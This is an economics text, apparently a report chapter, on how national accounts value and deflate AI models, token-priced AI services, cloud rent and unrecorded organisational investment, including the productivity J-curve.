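Statisticians can infer little about a model's value from its cost, because a model that sells poorly can cost as much as one that dominates the market. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, calculate that a model with a gross margin of 60 percent and the sales growth of the leading developers needs to reach annualized revenue of about three times its cost within a month of launch to repay its development. For training runs that cost between $100 million and $1 billion, that is roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year.

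Labs keep investing anyway, because they build several models from one training run and carry what they learn into the next. A model can therefore be worth less than it cost while the lab's accumulated knowledge is worth much more. Cost is also an unreliable measure of what data is worth, because, as Bontadini and colleagues observe, a dataset can gain value just because better models become available to use it.

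Valuing models at cost also affects the deflator. If statisticians deflate a lab's output with the prices of its inputs, measured output grows exactly as fast as inputs, and the lab's measured TFP can't rise however much its methods improve. Any speed-up from using AI in research would also be missing from it. Korinek and McKelvey instead use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance falls by about two thirds each year, so the same amount of computing produces about three times as much training as the year before, and the lab's TFP rises rapidly. The adjustment rests on benchmark scores, though, and they accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain.

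### How quickly models lose value

A model's weights don't wear out, so any loss of value comes from competition with newer models. Zhang and colleagues measured this loss with weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from nearly every major lab. They reconstructed the sales from archived web pages, multiplied usage by posted prices, and tracked each version's share of total revenue between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of weights sold under its own name.

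The main sample has 176 versions, 62 of them at the frontier, meaning among the most capable tenth when they came out. Measurement starts four weeks after launch, to give developers time to adopt the new version. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in the next twelve weeks and had about 4 percent of it left after a year. Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share, while price cuts accounted for almost none of it. Labs keep a version available for a median of sixteen months, so it just passes the SNA's test of being used in production for more than a year, but by then it earns almost nothing.

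The official rates are much slower, as the following table shows for a training run that cost 100.

| Treatment | Loss per year | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA: research at a scientific research firm | 16% | 84 | 71 | 59 |
| BEA: research at a software publisher | 22% | 78 | 61 | 47 |
| BEA: software for own use | 33% | 67 | 45 | 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues: a lab's carried-over capability | 39–50% | 50–61 | 25–37 | 12–22 |
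| Zhang and colleagues: one model version | 96% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row covers the data, methods and partly trained models that a lab carries into its next release. Zhang and colleagues estimate the depreciation rate of these assets from how fast a lab's lead over the other top labs shrinks after it releases a better model. No lab discloses how it splits development spending between these assets and individual versions, so nobody knows which depreciation rate should apply to most of the money.

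The 96 percent is a fall in share of a market that was growing about twelvefold a year. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's dollar revenue fell by only 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues argue that share is still the right measure, because depreciation compares old and new assets at the same date, and a growing market raises the earnings of both. That is the standard definition of depreciation, but market growth still affects user cost, which subtracts any gain in an asset's price. They calculate that a version worth $100 million has to earn at a rate of about $330 million a year. If the market more than quadruples in a year, subtracting the owner's gain lowers that to about $180 million.

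The marketplace is also unusual because its customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy there. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but took seven months to lose half their share of role-play, and they lost no share of translation in their first year. The true rate for versions across the whole economy is probably below 96 percent, but that estimate would have to be far too high for the true rate to be near BEA's rates.

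The UN draft instead suggests a long service life for AI programs that improve as people use them. That advice doesn't fit a frontier model with frozen weights. Even a model that kept learning would lose revenue if its rivals improved faster.

### Capital deepening or TFP

In a growth account, a recorded model is capital, so growth in the stock of models counts as capital deepening. The depreciation rate determines when that deepening appears. Suppose an economy with a GDP of 100 doubles its annual training spending from 0.2 to 0.4 and keeps it there. Each year's models go into use the following year, and their owners require a 10 percent return.

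If models lose 96 percent of their value a year, the doubling adds 0.21 to GDP in the first year of use, a further 0.01 in the second, and nothing after that. A statistician who assumes 22 percent depreciation credits capital with only 0.06 in the first year and leaves the other 0.15 in TFP. In the second year the statistician credits capital with another 0.05, although output has grown by only 0.01, so measured TFP falls. A surge in training therefore makes TFP growth look too high at first and then too low, the reverse of the productivity J-curve.

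Undervaluing a model moves part of its contribution from capital to TFP. Say statisticians record a model at its cost of 100, but it is worth 300 and earns 318 after running costs in its one year of use. At a user cost of 106 percent of recorded value, the growth account attributes 106 to the model and leaves 212 unexplained. If the lab charges what the model is worth, the 212 appears in the lab's TFP. If competition forces the price down, customers keep the gain and it appears in their TFP. Had statisticians recorded the model at 300, the lab's TFP would have jumped in the year of training, and the whole 318 would have counted as the contribution of capital in the year of use.

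In the example with 96 percent depreciation, the economy spends an extra 0.2 a year on training and gets 0.21 back, so replacement uses up nearly the whole gain, an even larger share than it does for servers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 76 to 86 percent of investment in model versions is replacement of this kind, even with spending growing by 65 to 170 percent a year. Training therefore adds much to what people can consume only if models are worth well over their cost. Forecasters who expect ever larger training runs to raise growth are relying on that surplus, which shows up as TFP when models are valued at cost.

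## Paying for AI by the token: subscriptions, cloud services and their prices

A lab recovers the cost of a trained model by selling its use. Some customers subscribe to a finished product such as ChatGPT, usually at a monthly price per person. Others connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and pay by the token. A token is a chunk of text, about three quarters of a word on average, and labs charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, a million tokens cost $45 if the model read half of them and wrote the other half.

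Who pays determines whether the money counts in GDP. The price index determines how much AI statisticians think it bought.

### Model access as rent

If an insurance company pays $4 million a year for a model that reads claims, statisticians subtract the payment from the insurer's output as intermediate consumption, as they do with its electricity bill. If the insurer bought servers and trained its own model instead, they would record an investment, followed by a yearly flow of capital services. The work and the kind of equipment are the same in both cases, but the equipment has a different owner.

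Bontadini and colleagues call the servers and models behind such payments shadow capital. They treat the payment as rent:

payments for AI services = user cost of AI capital × shadow capital

Nobody can observe how much shadow capital a customer uses, but the payments are visible. If they are rent, they belong with the income that AI capital earns in the industry that uses it. Its ratio to wages in that industry should then be:

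corrected ratio = (recorded AI capital income + payments for AI services) ÷ wages

Industries that sell AI need the opposite correction, because their recorded profits include rent on capital that is at work elsewhere.

Suppose the industries that use AI pay wages of 60, earn 2 from AI systems they own and pay 4 for model access. The sellers pay wages of 5 and record AI capital income of 5, of which 4 comes from those customers.

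| | Wages | Recorded AI capital income | Ratio to wages | Corrected AI capital income | Ratio to wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 6 | 10% |
| AI sellers | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Both | 65 | 7 | 10.8% | 7 | 10.8% |

The total stays the same because the correction only moves 4 from one group to the other. An economist with only national figures gets the right ratio but cannot see that most of the AI is at work among the users.

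The errors no longer cancel if sellers have market power. Suppose the servers and models behind the payments have a user cost of 2.5, and the other 1.5 is profit that sellers earn because they have few rivals. Growth accountants usually credit capital with all the income left after wages, so they include the 1.5 even though it pays for no equipment. The true total is then 5.5, and the economy-wide ratio is 8.5 percent.

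The formula also overcorrects slightly, because part of what customers pay covers the seller's staff and electricity. Korinek and McKelvey estimate these costs at roughly a tenth of AI service revenue for 2025, though the figure for wages is mostly an assumption.

Bontadini and colleagues found in US data from 1987 to 2024 that digital capital's share of income had risen sharply since 2017, but mainly inside the software industry. Adding other industries' cloud payments noticeably narrowed the gap between them and the software industry. The result is good evidence that official figures understate the spread of rented computing, but weaker evidence about AI, because the researchers could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing.

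Forecasters use income shares to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If AI capital gets 10 percent cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of AI capital income to total wages rises by about 5 percent when the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by about 5 percent when it is 0.5. Leaving cloud payments out of AI capital income keeps the measured ratio in AI-using industries too low just as AI gets cheaper. This lowers the estimated elasticity and makes AI look worse at replacing workers than it is.

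Using data for nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019, the paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labour. In a simulation based on a more detailed version of the same model, computing and software prices fall by 10 percent a year, the share of income going to computing and software reaches zero within 30 years, and labour's share rises. This is what we would expect in an economy with weak links, where tasks that are hard to automate limit output however cheap the others become. But the estimates predate generative AI and use official capital data that leave out cloud payments, so by the paper's own argument they are probably too low.

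The paper is less convincing on TFP. It argues that when AI spending surges, the missing output outweighs the missing input, so TFP growth in AI-using industries looks too low. But as with other unrecorded investment, these two errors push measured TFP in opposite directions, and they can cancel exactly. Suppose an industry's output rises from 101 to 102 as its AI payments rise from 1 to 2, with prices and everything else unchanged. If statisticians subtract the payments, value added stays at 100 and TFP is flat. If they count the payments as rent, value added grows by 1 percent, but AI capital, which has a weight of 1 percent, doubles and accounts for that growth, so TFP is flat again. In this case, the misclassification hides capital deepening and the output it produces, but it doesn't distort TFP.

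### When a cloud contract makes the user an owner

The 2025 edition of the SNA treats some cloud customers as owners of what they rent. For hardware, ownership depends on who bears the operating risk, according to the Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*. If the provider bears it, the provider owns the servers and sells a cloud service. A customer who has a long-term contract for a dedicated server and bears the risk has in effect bought the server on credit, so statisticians record a financial lease and count the server as the customer's investment. For software, ownership depends on the length of the licence.

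| Contract | Owner in the accounts | The user's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term use of a dedicated server, user bears the operating risk | User | Investment, through a financial lease |
| Software licence for a year or more, including in the cloud | User | Investment |
| Software licence for less than a year | Seller | Intermediate consumption |
| Shared servers, billed by use | Cloud company | Intermediate consumption |
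| Model access, billed by the token | Lab or cloud company | Intermediate consumption |

One-year licences count as investment for a practical reason. Many renew automatically, and statisticians can't easily tell them apart from longer ones.

A firm that pays by the token meets none of the conditions for ownership. It shares the servers with thousands of other customers, takes no risk on them and can leave at any time. The new rules therefore count some long contracts in the user's capital stock but leave out pay-per-token use, which Bontadini and colleagues consider the fastest-growing part of AI-related cloud spending. During the consultation on the SNA's digital chapter, one comment noted that its section on AI did not mention AI services. The drafters proposed adding a few words on "artificial intelligence computing services" to the section on cloud computing, according to the United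 Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

Contract length can therefore change GDP by itself. If a firm replaces a two-year software licence with a monthly subscription to the same program at the same price, the purchase moves from investment to intermediate consumption. Measured GDP falls by the amount of the payment, although the firm works as before. According to the United Nations draft of the chapter, the move from owned equipment to cloud services makes it harder to analyse what computing contributes to growth and TFP.

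Statisticians also have little data to apply the rules to. For US cloud services, BEA relies on revenue figures from the market research firm International Data Corporation, because the census categories included unrelated products. By that measure, spending grew 27 percent a year between 2017 and 2022. When BEA asked multinational companies about their cloud sales, few answered, and some that only used cloud services reported selling them.

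### Households and free users

A household's subscription is consumption, so GDP includes its full price. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot, GDP includes $240 a year. If the person's employer pays instead, statisticians subtract the $240, and GDP rises only if the employee produces more. Carpinelli and colleagues count a government agency's purchase as government spending and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre as an export.

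Nobody has data on how AI services divide between these buyers and domestic firms. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final uses, meaning anything other than intermediate consumption, and conclude that within months the revenue of new data centres could add about as much to GDP as building them did. Their assumption looks optimistic given the revenue estimates of Bontadini and colleagues, who count $72 billion in worldwide sales of AI software and services in 2025. Only $19 billion of that came from applications for end users, and businesses bought some of those. Exports and the computing that labs rent to train models are also final uses, so the assumption could still hold. But the AI services that American firms buy as intermediate inputs will raise GDP only by making those firms more productive.

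Free use of AI adds nothing directly to GDP, because statisticians value a commercial product at its price. The United Nations draft argues that GDP still includes the cost of providing it, because companies recover that cost from subscribers to their paid versions or from advertisers, who pass it on in the prices of their products.

That argument assumes that the company covers its costs. Suppose a lab earns 100 from subscribers, rents 60 of computing to serve them, and uses investors' money to rent another 30 for free users. The lab's value added is 10 and the cloud company's is 90, if the cloud company buys no inputs from other firms. Without the free users, the figures would be 40 and 60. GDP is 100 either way, so the extra computing does not add to it.

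Free AI can lower GDP. If a household uses a chatbot to fill in a tax return and saves the $200 it used to pay an accountant, GDP falls by $200 unless the household spends the money on something else. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI's benefit to consumers to be well above what consumers pay. Their measure of AI output starts from the computing that labs use, so it includes free use.

### The price of a unit of AI

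If spending on AI doubles while the price index falls by half, real AI output quadruples, so the choice of index affects the estimate as much as the spending does.

The most common price index is the matched-model index, which compares only the prices of products on sale in both periods. If an AI model costs $10 per million tokens and a new one comes out at the same price but gets twice as much done, this index doesn't change. For digital goods, the United Nations draft recommends hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature and adjusts the new product's price accordingly. Bontadini and colleagues reply that this method works best when products improve steadily along a fixed set of features, but that AI often improves in jumps.

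According to Brookings' *Counting AI*, statistical agencies often value a firm's own AI systems at cost and apply a general software deflator, so they can miss quality gains entirely.

Bontadini and colleagues tried another method on 21 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI released between March 2023 and March 2026. They averaged each model's input and output token prices and scaled the results so that GPT-4's $45 equaled 100. They then divided by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 and scored about 35 percent higher, so its capability-adjusted price was 20 ÷ 1.35, or 14.8. They fitted a trend to these adjusted prices, giving less weight to six premium-priced models and none to two outliers.

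Posted prices fell by 24.5 percent a year and capability-adjusted prices by 38.5 percent. The estimates are imprecise because they cover so few models. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 46 percent fall to a 6 percent rise for posted prices, and from a 56 percent fall to a 14 percent fall for adjusted prices.

A more basic problem is that the scale of the capability score is arbitrary. Its makers set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 about 15 percent better. With scores of 30 and 50, the gap would still be 20 points, but GPT-5 would count as 67 percent better and the adjusted price would fall much faster. Such a score can be used to rank models, but not to work out how many units of the older model a customer would accept in place of the newer one, which is what a deflator requires.

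### AI output growing by more than 2,000 percent a year

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025, which means that output in each year was about 24 times that of the year before.

They begin with the electricity that AI data centres use. From the power consumption of each type of chip, they work out how many hours the chips ran, then convert the hours to dollars at rental prices. This gives the $90 billion and $219 billion of computing for 2024 and 2025 mentioned above. Estimates based on chip sales roughly agree after adjusting for geographic coverage. They assign half of the computing to research and the other half to inference, which means running finished models to answer requests.

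The inference price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. An earlier study sorted OpenRouter's models into performance tiers and recorded the cheapest model in each tier every week. Korinek and McKelvey chain these prices into a monthly index, adding each new tier the month after it appears. The index falls by about 97 percent a year. The number of tokens models use to answer benchmark questions has also grown 2.2-fold each year, and correcting for this leaves a fall of 94 percent. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much inference as it did a year earlier.

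Inference spending in 2024 was 2.45 times its 2023 level, and 2.45 × 16 is about 39. Training output was about 9 times as large, because physical computing tripled and better methods nearly tripled what each unit of computing achieved. The average of 39 and 9 is 24.

The price index is responsible for most of this. The next table applies four indexes to the same increase in spending, 145 percent.

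| Price index | Price change per year | Growth in real AI services |
|---|---|---|
| No change in price | 0% | 145% |
| Posted token prices of leading models | −24.5% | about 225% |
| The same, divided by capability score | −38.5% | about 300% |
| Cheapest model at a given performance | −94% | about 3,800% |

The last two rows differ because they cover prices that matter to different customers. Bontadini and colleagues track what labs charge for their leading models, which falls slowly because labs use much of their progress to offer something better for similar money. Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price this year for last year's performance. A firm that only needs claims forms sorted gets most of the 94 percent price cut, while a firm that always buys the best model gets much less.

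Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people often use powerful models for trivial tasks, and the Federal Reserve (2026) has cautioned that strong benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to work tasks. The estimate also assumes that AI companies' profit margins on inference stayed roughly constant.

### Why GDP barely moves

Much of this output goes to domestic firms as an intermediate input. If statisticians raise their estimate of how much AI a lab sold to a bank, they also raise their estimate of how much AI the bank used up, so total value added stays the same. Only investment and sales to households, governments and foreigners can raise GDP directly. Official statistics include no quality adjustment close to this scale for these sales.

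The dollar amounts are also small. Korinek and McKelvey compute an "AI GDP" by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island that imports electricity and labour, exports AI services and invests in new models. The island's GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines and less than 1 percent of the economy. They explain that revenue grows only moderately because falling prices for a given level of AI quality largely offset the growth in quantity, though by their own figures AI GDP still more than doubles every year in dollars.

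In 2023 prices, the island's GDP in 2025 is $31 trillion, about the size of the US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use so much because it is now cheap, often for things that weren't worth doing before. The growth rate is a reasonable estimate of how fast AI capacity has grown, but a poor measure of how much people gained.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an upper bound. If all the quality gains in AI services had passed straight into final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Even this bound depends heavily on the index formula, because the price of AI services fell by 94 percent in 2025, and an input whose price changes that much has no single correct weight. AI services were worth about 0.2 percent of GDP in 2024, and their real quantity rose by more than 3,700 percent in 2025. That increase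 was worth about 8.5 percent of GDP at 2024 prices, but only about half a percent at 2025 prices. US statisticians use a Fisher index, the geometric mean of the growth factors from the two calculations, which gives a little over 4 points.

### Computers in the 1990s and AI today

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) reports that the US consumer price index for computers, which is adjusted for quality, fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. AI prices would fall that far in under three years at the trial index's rate of 38.5 percent a year. Jonathan Haskel, who helped create the trial index, puts the fall in AI prices at about 30 percent a year on his website and compares it with hardware prices in the 1990s and 2000s (Haskel 2026).

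The comparison with 1990s computers works for prices but not for GDP. Firms in the 1990s mostly bought their computers, so the purchases counted as investment. A falling price index raised real investment, and therefore real GDP, and then the capital stock of the firms that bought the machines. Economists who studied the pickup in US productivity after 1995 credited part of it to TFP growth at the makers of computers and chips, and part to capital deepening among their customers. A firm that pays for AI by the token isn't investing, so a better price index would not raise its real investment.

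Semiconductors, which computer makers buy as an input, are a closer match. Korinek and McKelvey point out that quality-adjusted chip output grew enormously while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable. Official indexes still understated how fast chip prices were falling.

### What the deflator does to a forecast

Suppose an economy with a GDP of 100 spends 1 a year on AI, and the price of a given amount of AI falls by a third every year. The same spending then buys 50 percent more AI each year, which customers use to produce 0.5 more output. Statisticians might treat AI as a service that firms use up or as a short-lived asset that firms buy, and their price index might or might not reflect the falling price.

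| Treatment of AI | Price index | AI makers' TFP | Users' capital deepening | Users' TFP | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service used up | Misses improvement | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Service used up | Catches improvement | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short-lived asset | Misses improvement | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short-lived asset | Catches improvement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

(Contributions to yearly growth in percentage points, once each year's AI has gone into use.)

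When AI is counted as a service, the price index only determines which industry gets credit for the TFP. A forecaster who correctly expects AI to raise TFP in banks and hospitals could therefore find the growth recorded in the statistics for software companies. When AI is counted as an asset, a better index doubles measured growth, because the improved AI counts as extra investment when firms buy it and as extra capital when they use it.

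Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, expect AI to raise TFP among its producers and the use of intangible capital elsewhere. They find that software producers make up about 6 percent of the US nonfarm business economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the pickup in TFP growth after 2017. Some of that concentration could come from the price indexes, because a faster-falling software deflator shifts measured TFP growth from software's customers to its producers.

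A change of method could also look like an acceleration. If US statisticians adopted the 94 percent price fall for AI services that households buy, but applied it only from 2027 onwards, measured growth would jump in 2027 even if nothing about AI had changed that year. If they kept today's deflators, an actual acceleration in AI sold to households might not show up in real GDP. In a policy brief based on the same research, the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE 2026) recommends that agencies start building separate AI accounts now, which would let economists compare deflators without changing headline GDP.

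Korinek and McKelvey accept that AI is still too small for its mismeasurement to change the headline figures much. They worry about what happens if AI becomes a substitute for labour. Better chips still needed people to use them, which limited how far they could raise output. If AI can do the work itself, customers will compare its price with wages rather than with the price of last year's AI. The price might then stop falling so quickly, and growth in AI capacity would pass into GDP, possibly suddenly. Quality-adjusted AI output couldn't be used to detect this change, because it was already growing by more than 2,000 percent a year while the economy grew at an ordinary rate. Dollar spending would be a better guide, since AI's share of all spending would climb once its price stopped falling.

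## Reorganising firms around AI: investment that nobody records

The price of a model is often only the first cost of using it. Suppose an insurer buys access to a model that reads claims. The insurer still has to decide which claims the model may settle alone, rewrite the procedures for the rest and teach staff to check the model's work. To do this, it takes twenty experienced claims handlers off their normal duties for six months, and their wages come to $1 million. The insurer settles fewer claims during those months, and then saves money for years.

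The accounts treat this investment as a running cost, as they do the AI project that Sytsma compares with a factory. If the insurer hires consultants instead, statisticians subtract the consultants' fee as intermediate consumption. In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) explain that such investments have no physical form, tend to be one-off and are hard to quantify.

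Organisational capital is the lasting value of a firm's procedures and ways of working. Economists usually estimate it by a rule of thumb, counting 30 percent of selling, general and administrative costs as investment. GDP leaves it out, along with other intangible assets such as staff training, branding and market research. *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?*, by van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, uses accounts that add the missing assets. Between 2011 and 2019, US firms invested 7.1 percent of the market economy's value added in intangibles that GDP includes, mainly software and research, and 10.6 percent in those it leaves out. The figures were 4.3 and 11.9 percent for the United Kingdom, and 5.2 and 8.3 percent for nine EU countries.

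### Deriving the J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out how this omission affects measured TFP. A recurring puzzle motivated the paper: factories took a generation to reorganise around electric motors, and in 1987 Solow complained that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

They start from the usual growth equation and make two changes. True output is recorded output plus unrecorded investment, and the inputs are labour, recorded capital and the hidden stock that past unrecorded investment has built up. Subtracting true TFP growth from measured TFP growth then gives the error:

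error = a × growth of hidden stock − b × (growth of unrecorded investment − measured TFP growth)

Here a is the hidden stock's income and b is unrecorded investment, both as shares of true output. The term with a is the effect of the missing input, and the term with b is the effect of the missing output.

When a technology is new, the hidden stock is tiny and investment in it grows fast, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later the stock is large and investment levels off, so measured TFP growth is too high. If a and b are about equal, the sign of the error depends mostly on whether investment or the stock is growing faster, and the error is close to zero when they grow at the same rate.

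In an invented economy, recorded output starts at 100, and hours, ordinary capital and efficiency never change. Unrecorded spending on reorganising work around AI rises by 1 a year for four years and then stays at 4. This spending builds a stock of new ways of working. The stock loses 20 percent of its value each year and its owners require a 10 percent return, so each unit of it adds 0.3 to output a year.

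| Year | Unrecorded investment | Hidden stock in use | Effect of missing output (points) | Effect of missing input (points) | Measured TFP growth | Recorded GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0% | 99.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7% | 98.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5% | 97.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.2 | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3% | 97.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.2 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9% | 98.5 |
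| 6 | 4 | 10.6 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7% | 99.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 12.4 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6% | 99.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 14.0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5% | 100.2 |
| 9 | 4 | 15.2 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4% | 100.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 16.1 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3% | 100.8 |

Recorded GDP eventually settles at 102. The later gains, discounted at 10 percent a year, equal what firms gave up to get them.

If true TFP were growing by 1 percent a year, statisticians would report growth of about 0.7 percent in year 4 and 1.9 percent in year 5. Measured growth would more than double only because firms stopped increasing their spending on reorganisation.

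Real accounts add a complication, because crediting recorded capital with all the income left after wages also gives it the hidden stock's earnings. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson correct for this and assume that the hidden stock grows as fast as recorded capital, which simplifies the result to:

true TFP growth = (1 − b) × measured TFP growth + b × (growth of unrecorded investment − growth of recorded capital)

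Suppose unrecorded investment is 5 percent of true output, measured TFP grows by 1 percent and recorded capital grows by 2 percent. If unrecorded investment grows by 10 percent, true TFP growth is 0.95 + 0.40, or 1.35 percent. If it grows by only 2 percent, true TFP growth is 0.95 percent, below the measured figure.

### What share prices imply about research, computers and software

Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer unrecorded investment from the stock market. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of assets that the books leave out. Using data on US listed companies from 1962 to 2017, they estimated how much market value was associated with each extra dollar of a given asset. For ordinary assets, the figure was almost exactly one dollar. For accumulated research, it was between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on what else the regression included,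 which suggests roughly one dollar of unrecorded assets for each dollar of recorded research.

They had no comparable data on firms' computers and software. They assumed a multiplier of 10, meaning nine unrecorded dollars of investment for each recorded dollar, because an earlier study had found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. They also tried multipliers of 5, 3 and 2.

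| Recorded asset | Market value per recorded dollar | Corrected TFP level against official level |
|---|---|---|
| Research | about 2, estimated each year | 1.6% lower (end of 2017) |
| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | 3.2% higher (end of 2016) |
| Software | 10, assumed | 12.4% higher (start of 2017) |
| Software | 5 | about 5.5% higher |
| Software | 3 | about 3% higher |
| Software | 2 | about 1.5% higher |

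(The last three rows scale the 12.4 percent in proportion to hidden spending, so they are approximate.)

Research adds little to the correction because firms have invested in it steadily for decades, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel. Software adds the most because investment in it has grown much faster than investment in other capital. But the size of the correction depends almost entirely on an assumed number, and the values tested in the paper give corrections that range from modest to very large.

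The simplified formula probably exaggerates the software figure too. When software investment outgrows other capital for decades, the hidden stock behind it eventually grows just as fast, and the unrecorded services of that stock offset the unrecorded output. The formula omits most of this offset because it ties the hidden stock to the growth of all recorded capital. This may be why the software curve began to dip in the 1990s and had not turned up, in level terms, by 2017.

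With all three assets and the multiplier of 10, corrected TFP is 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. But the correction doesn't explain the slowdown in US productivity growth, because it makes the slowdown larger. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. Corrected growth fell from 2.20 to 0.71 percent, a drop of 1.49 points. Firms were building unrecorded capital in both periods, and the official figures left out more growth in the first.

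Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also consider whether AI could already account for some of the shortfall. US GDP grew 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a gap worth $107 billion in 2017. Estimates of recorded corporate investment in AI ranged from $26 billion to $39 billion, so unrecorded investment would have to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to equal the gap. The researchers think such a ratio is plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years.

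That comparison matches a level of investment with a loss of growth. A steady $107 billion a year of hidden investment lowers recorded GDP once and then has no further effect on its growth, as the zeros from year 5 onwards in the invented example show. To hold growth down by 0.55 percentage points for eight years, hidden investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year, reaching more than $850 billion a year by the eighth.

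### Two ways to value the same assets

Bounfour and colleagues applied the stock-market method to listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2006 and 2020. They estimated the value of software from data rather than assuming it. They found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 points a year because of software alone, and by up to 1.6 points in 2019 because of software, research and organisational capital together. The software error stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period in Germany and the United Kingdom, and barely changed in France and Japan. They conclude that large unrecorded investment occurred mostly in the United States.

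Bounfour and colleagues had limited data. Company accounts in their sample did not report software, so they gave each firm its industry's ratio of software to total assets, and they estimated organisational capital from administrative costs. In some countries, the market valued a dollar of software or research at less than a dollar, which would mean no hidden investment. They treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the estimate for all five countries. They report that assuming zero hidden investment there instead does not change their conclusions. But treating low valuations as anomalies removes evidence that could count against the J-curve.

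Van Ark and colleagues value the same kind of assets at what firms spend on them, and their accounts imply a much smaller error. Between 2011 and 2019, unrecorded intangible investment in the United States grew by 5.0 percent a year in real terms, and the stock grew by 4.1 percent. If that stock earns about as much each year as firms put into it, the error in TFP growth is at most 10.6 percent of the difference between these growth rates, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even with these assets included, slower TFP growth remained the main cause of weak productivity after the financial crisis.

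The two figures differ partly because one is a peak and the other a nine-year average, but mostly because the methods value capital differently. The stock-market method is right if investors are paying for real assets that cost-based accounts undervalue. But investors also pay for market power and for hopes that may not come true, and the method counts both as hidden capital. That seems a likely source of error over a decade in which a few American technology companies became extremely profitable and expensive.

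### AI as a better way of innovating

Bontadini and colleagues include intangible assets in growth accounts and ask how AI changes the way they are produced. They treat AI as a new method of innovating. The standard example of such a method is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches described as a way to breed better corn for each locality, and so to make many inventions. AI may likewise speed up writing software, designing products, marketing and research.

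Their model has an upstream sector that makes intangible assets and a downstream sector that uses them. If AI makes TFP grow faster upstream, the economy gains twice:

extra growth in output per hour = upstream share of output × TFP lead + (intangibles' share of income ÷ labour share) × TFP lead

The first part, the production effect, is TFP growth in the upstream sector. The second, the use effect, is capital deepening, as cheaper intangibles lead firms to use more of them and then more of other capital. For the United States, Bontadini, Corrado and their co-authors assume a lead of 2.5 points a year, output and income shares of 0.15, and a labour share of 0.6. This gives a production effect of 0.375 points and a use effect of 0.625, for a total of 1 point a year. For Europe, a share of 0.10 and a lead of 1 point give a total of about 0.3 points.

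The size of the upstream sector explains most of the difference from past technologies. Between 1760 and 1800, steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, because making steam engines accounted for only 0.2 percent of the economy. Making intangible assets already accounts for 10 to 15 percent of GDP in many countries.

The weakest input is the TFP lead of software producers over US business as a whole, which rose from 2.1 points a year in 2012–2017 to 4.7 points in 2017–2024. Bontadini and colleagues credit the 2.6-point increase to generative AI, but five of those last seven years came before ChatGPT was on the market. They then apply the lead to all intangibles, including branding and organisation. Prices of intangible assets fell by 2.5 percent a year relative to other business output between 2019 and 2022, which supports the figure but doesn't show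 that AI caused it. The estimate is also a long-run growth rate, and the model doesn't show how many years the economy would take to reach it.

Official figures would depend on how many of these assets statisticians record. If they recorded none, growth in measured output per hour would rise by about 0.6 percentage points in the long run instead of 1.0, because measured output would exclude the fast-growing investment itself. Most of the 0.6 would appear as TFP growth.

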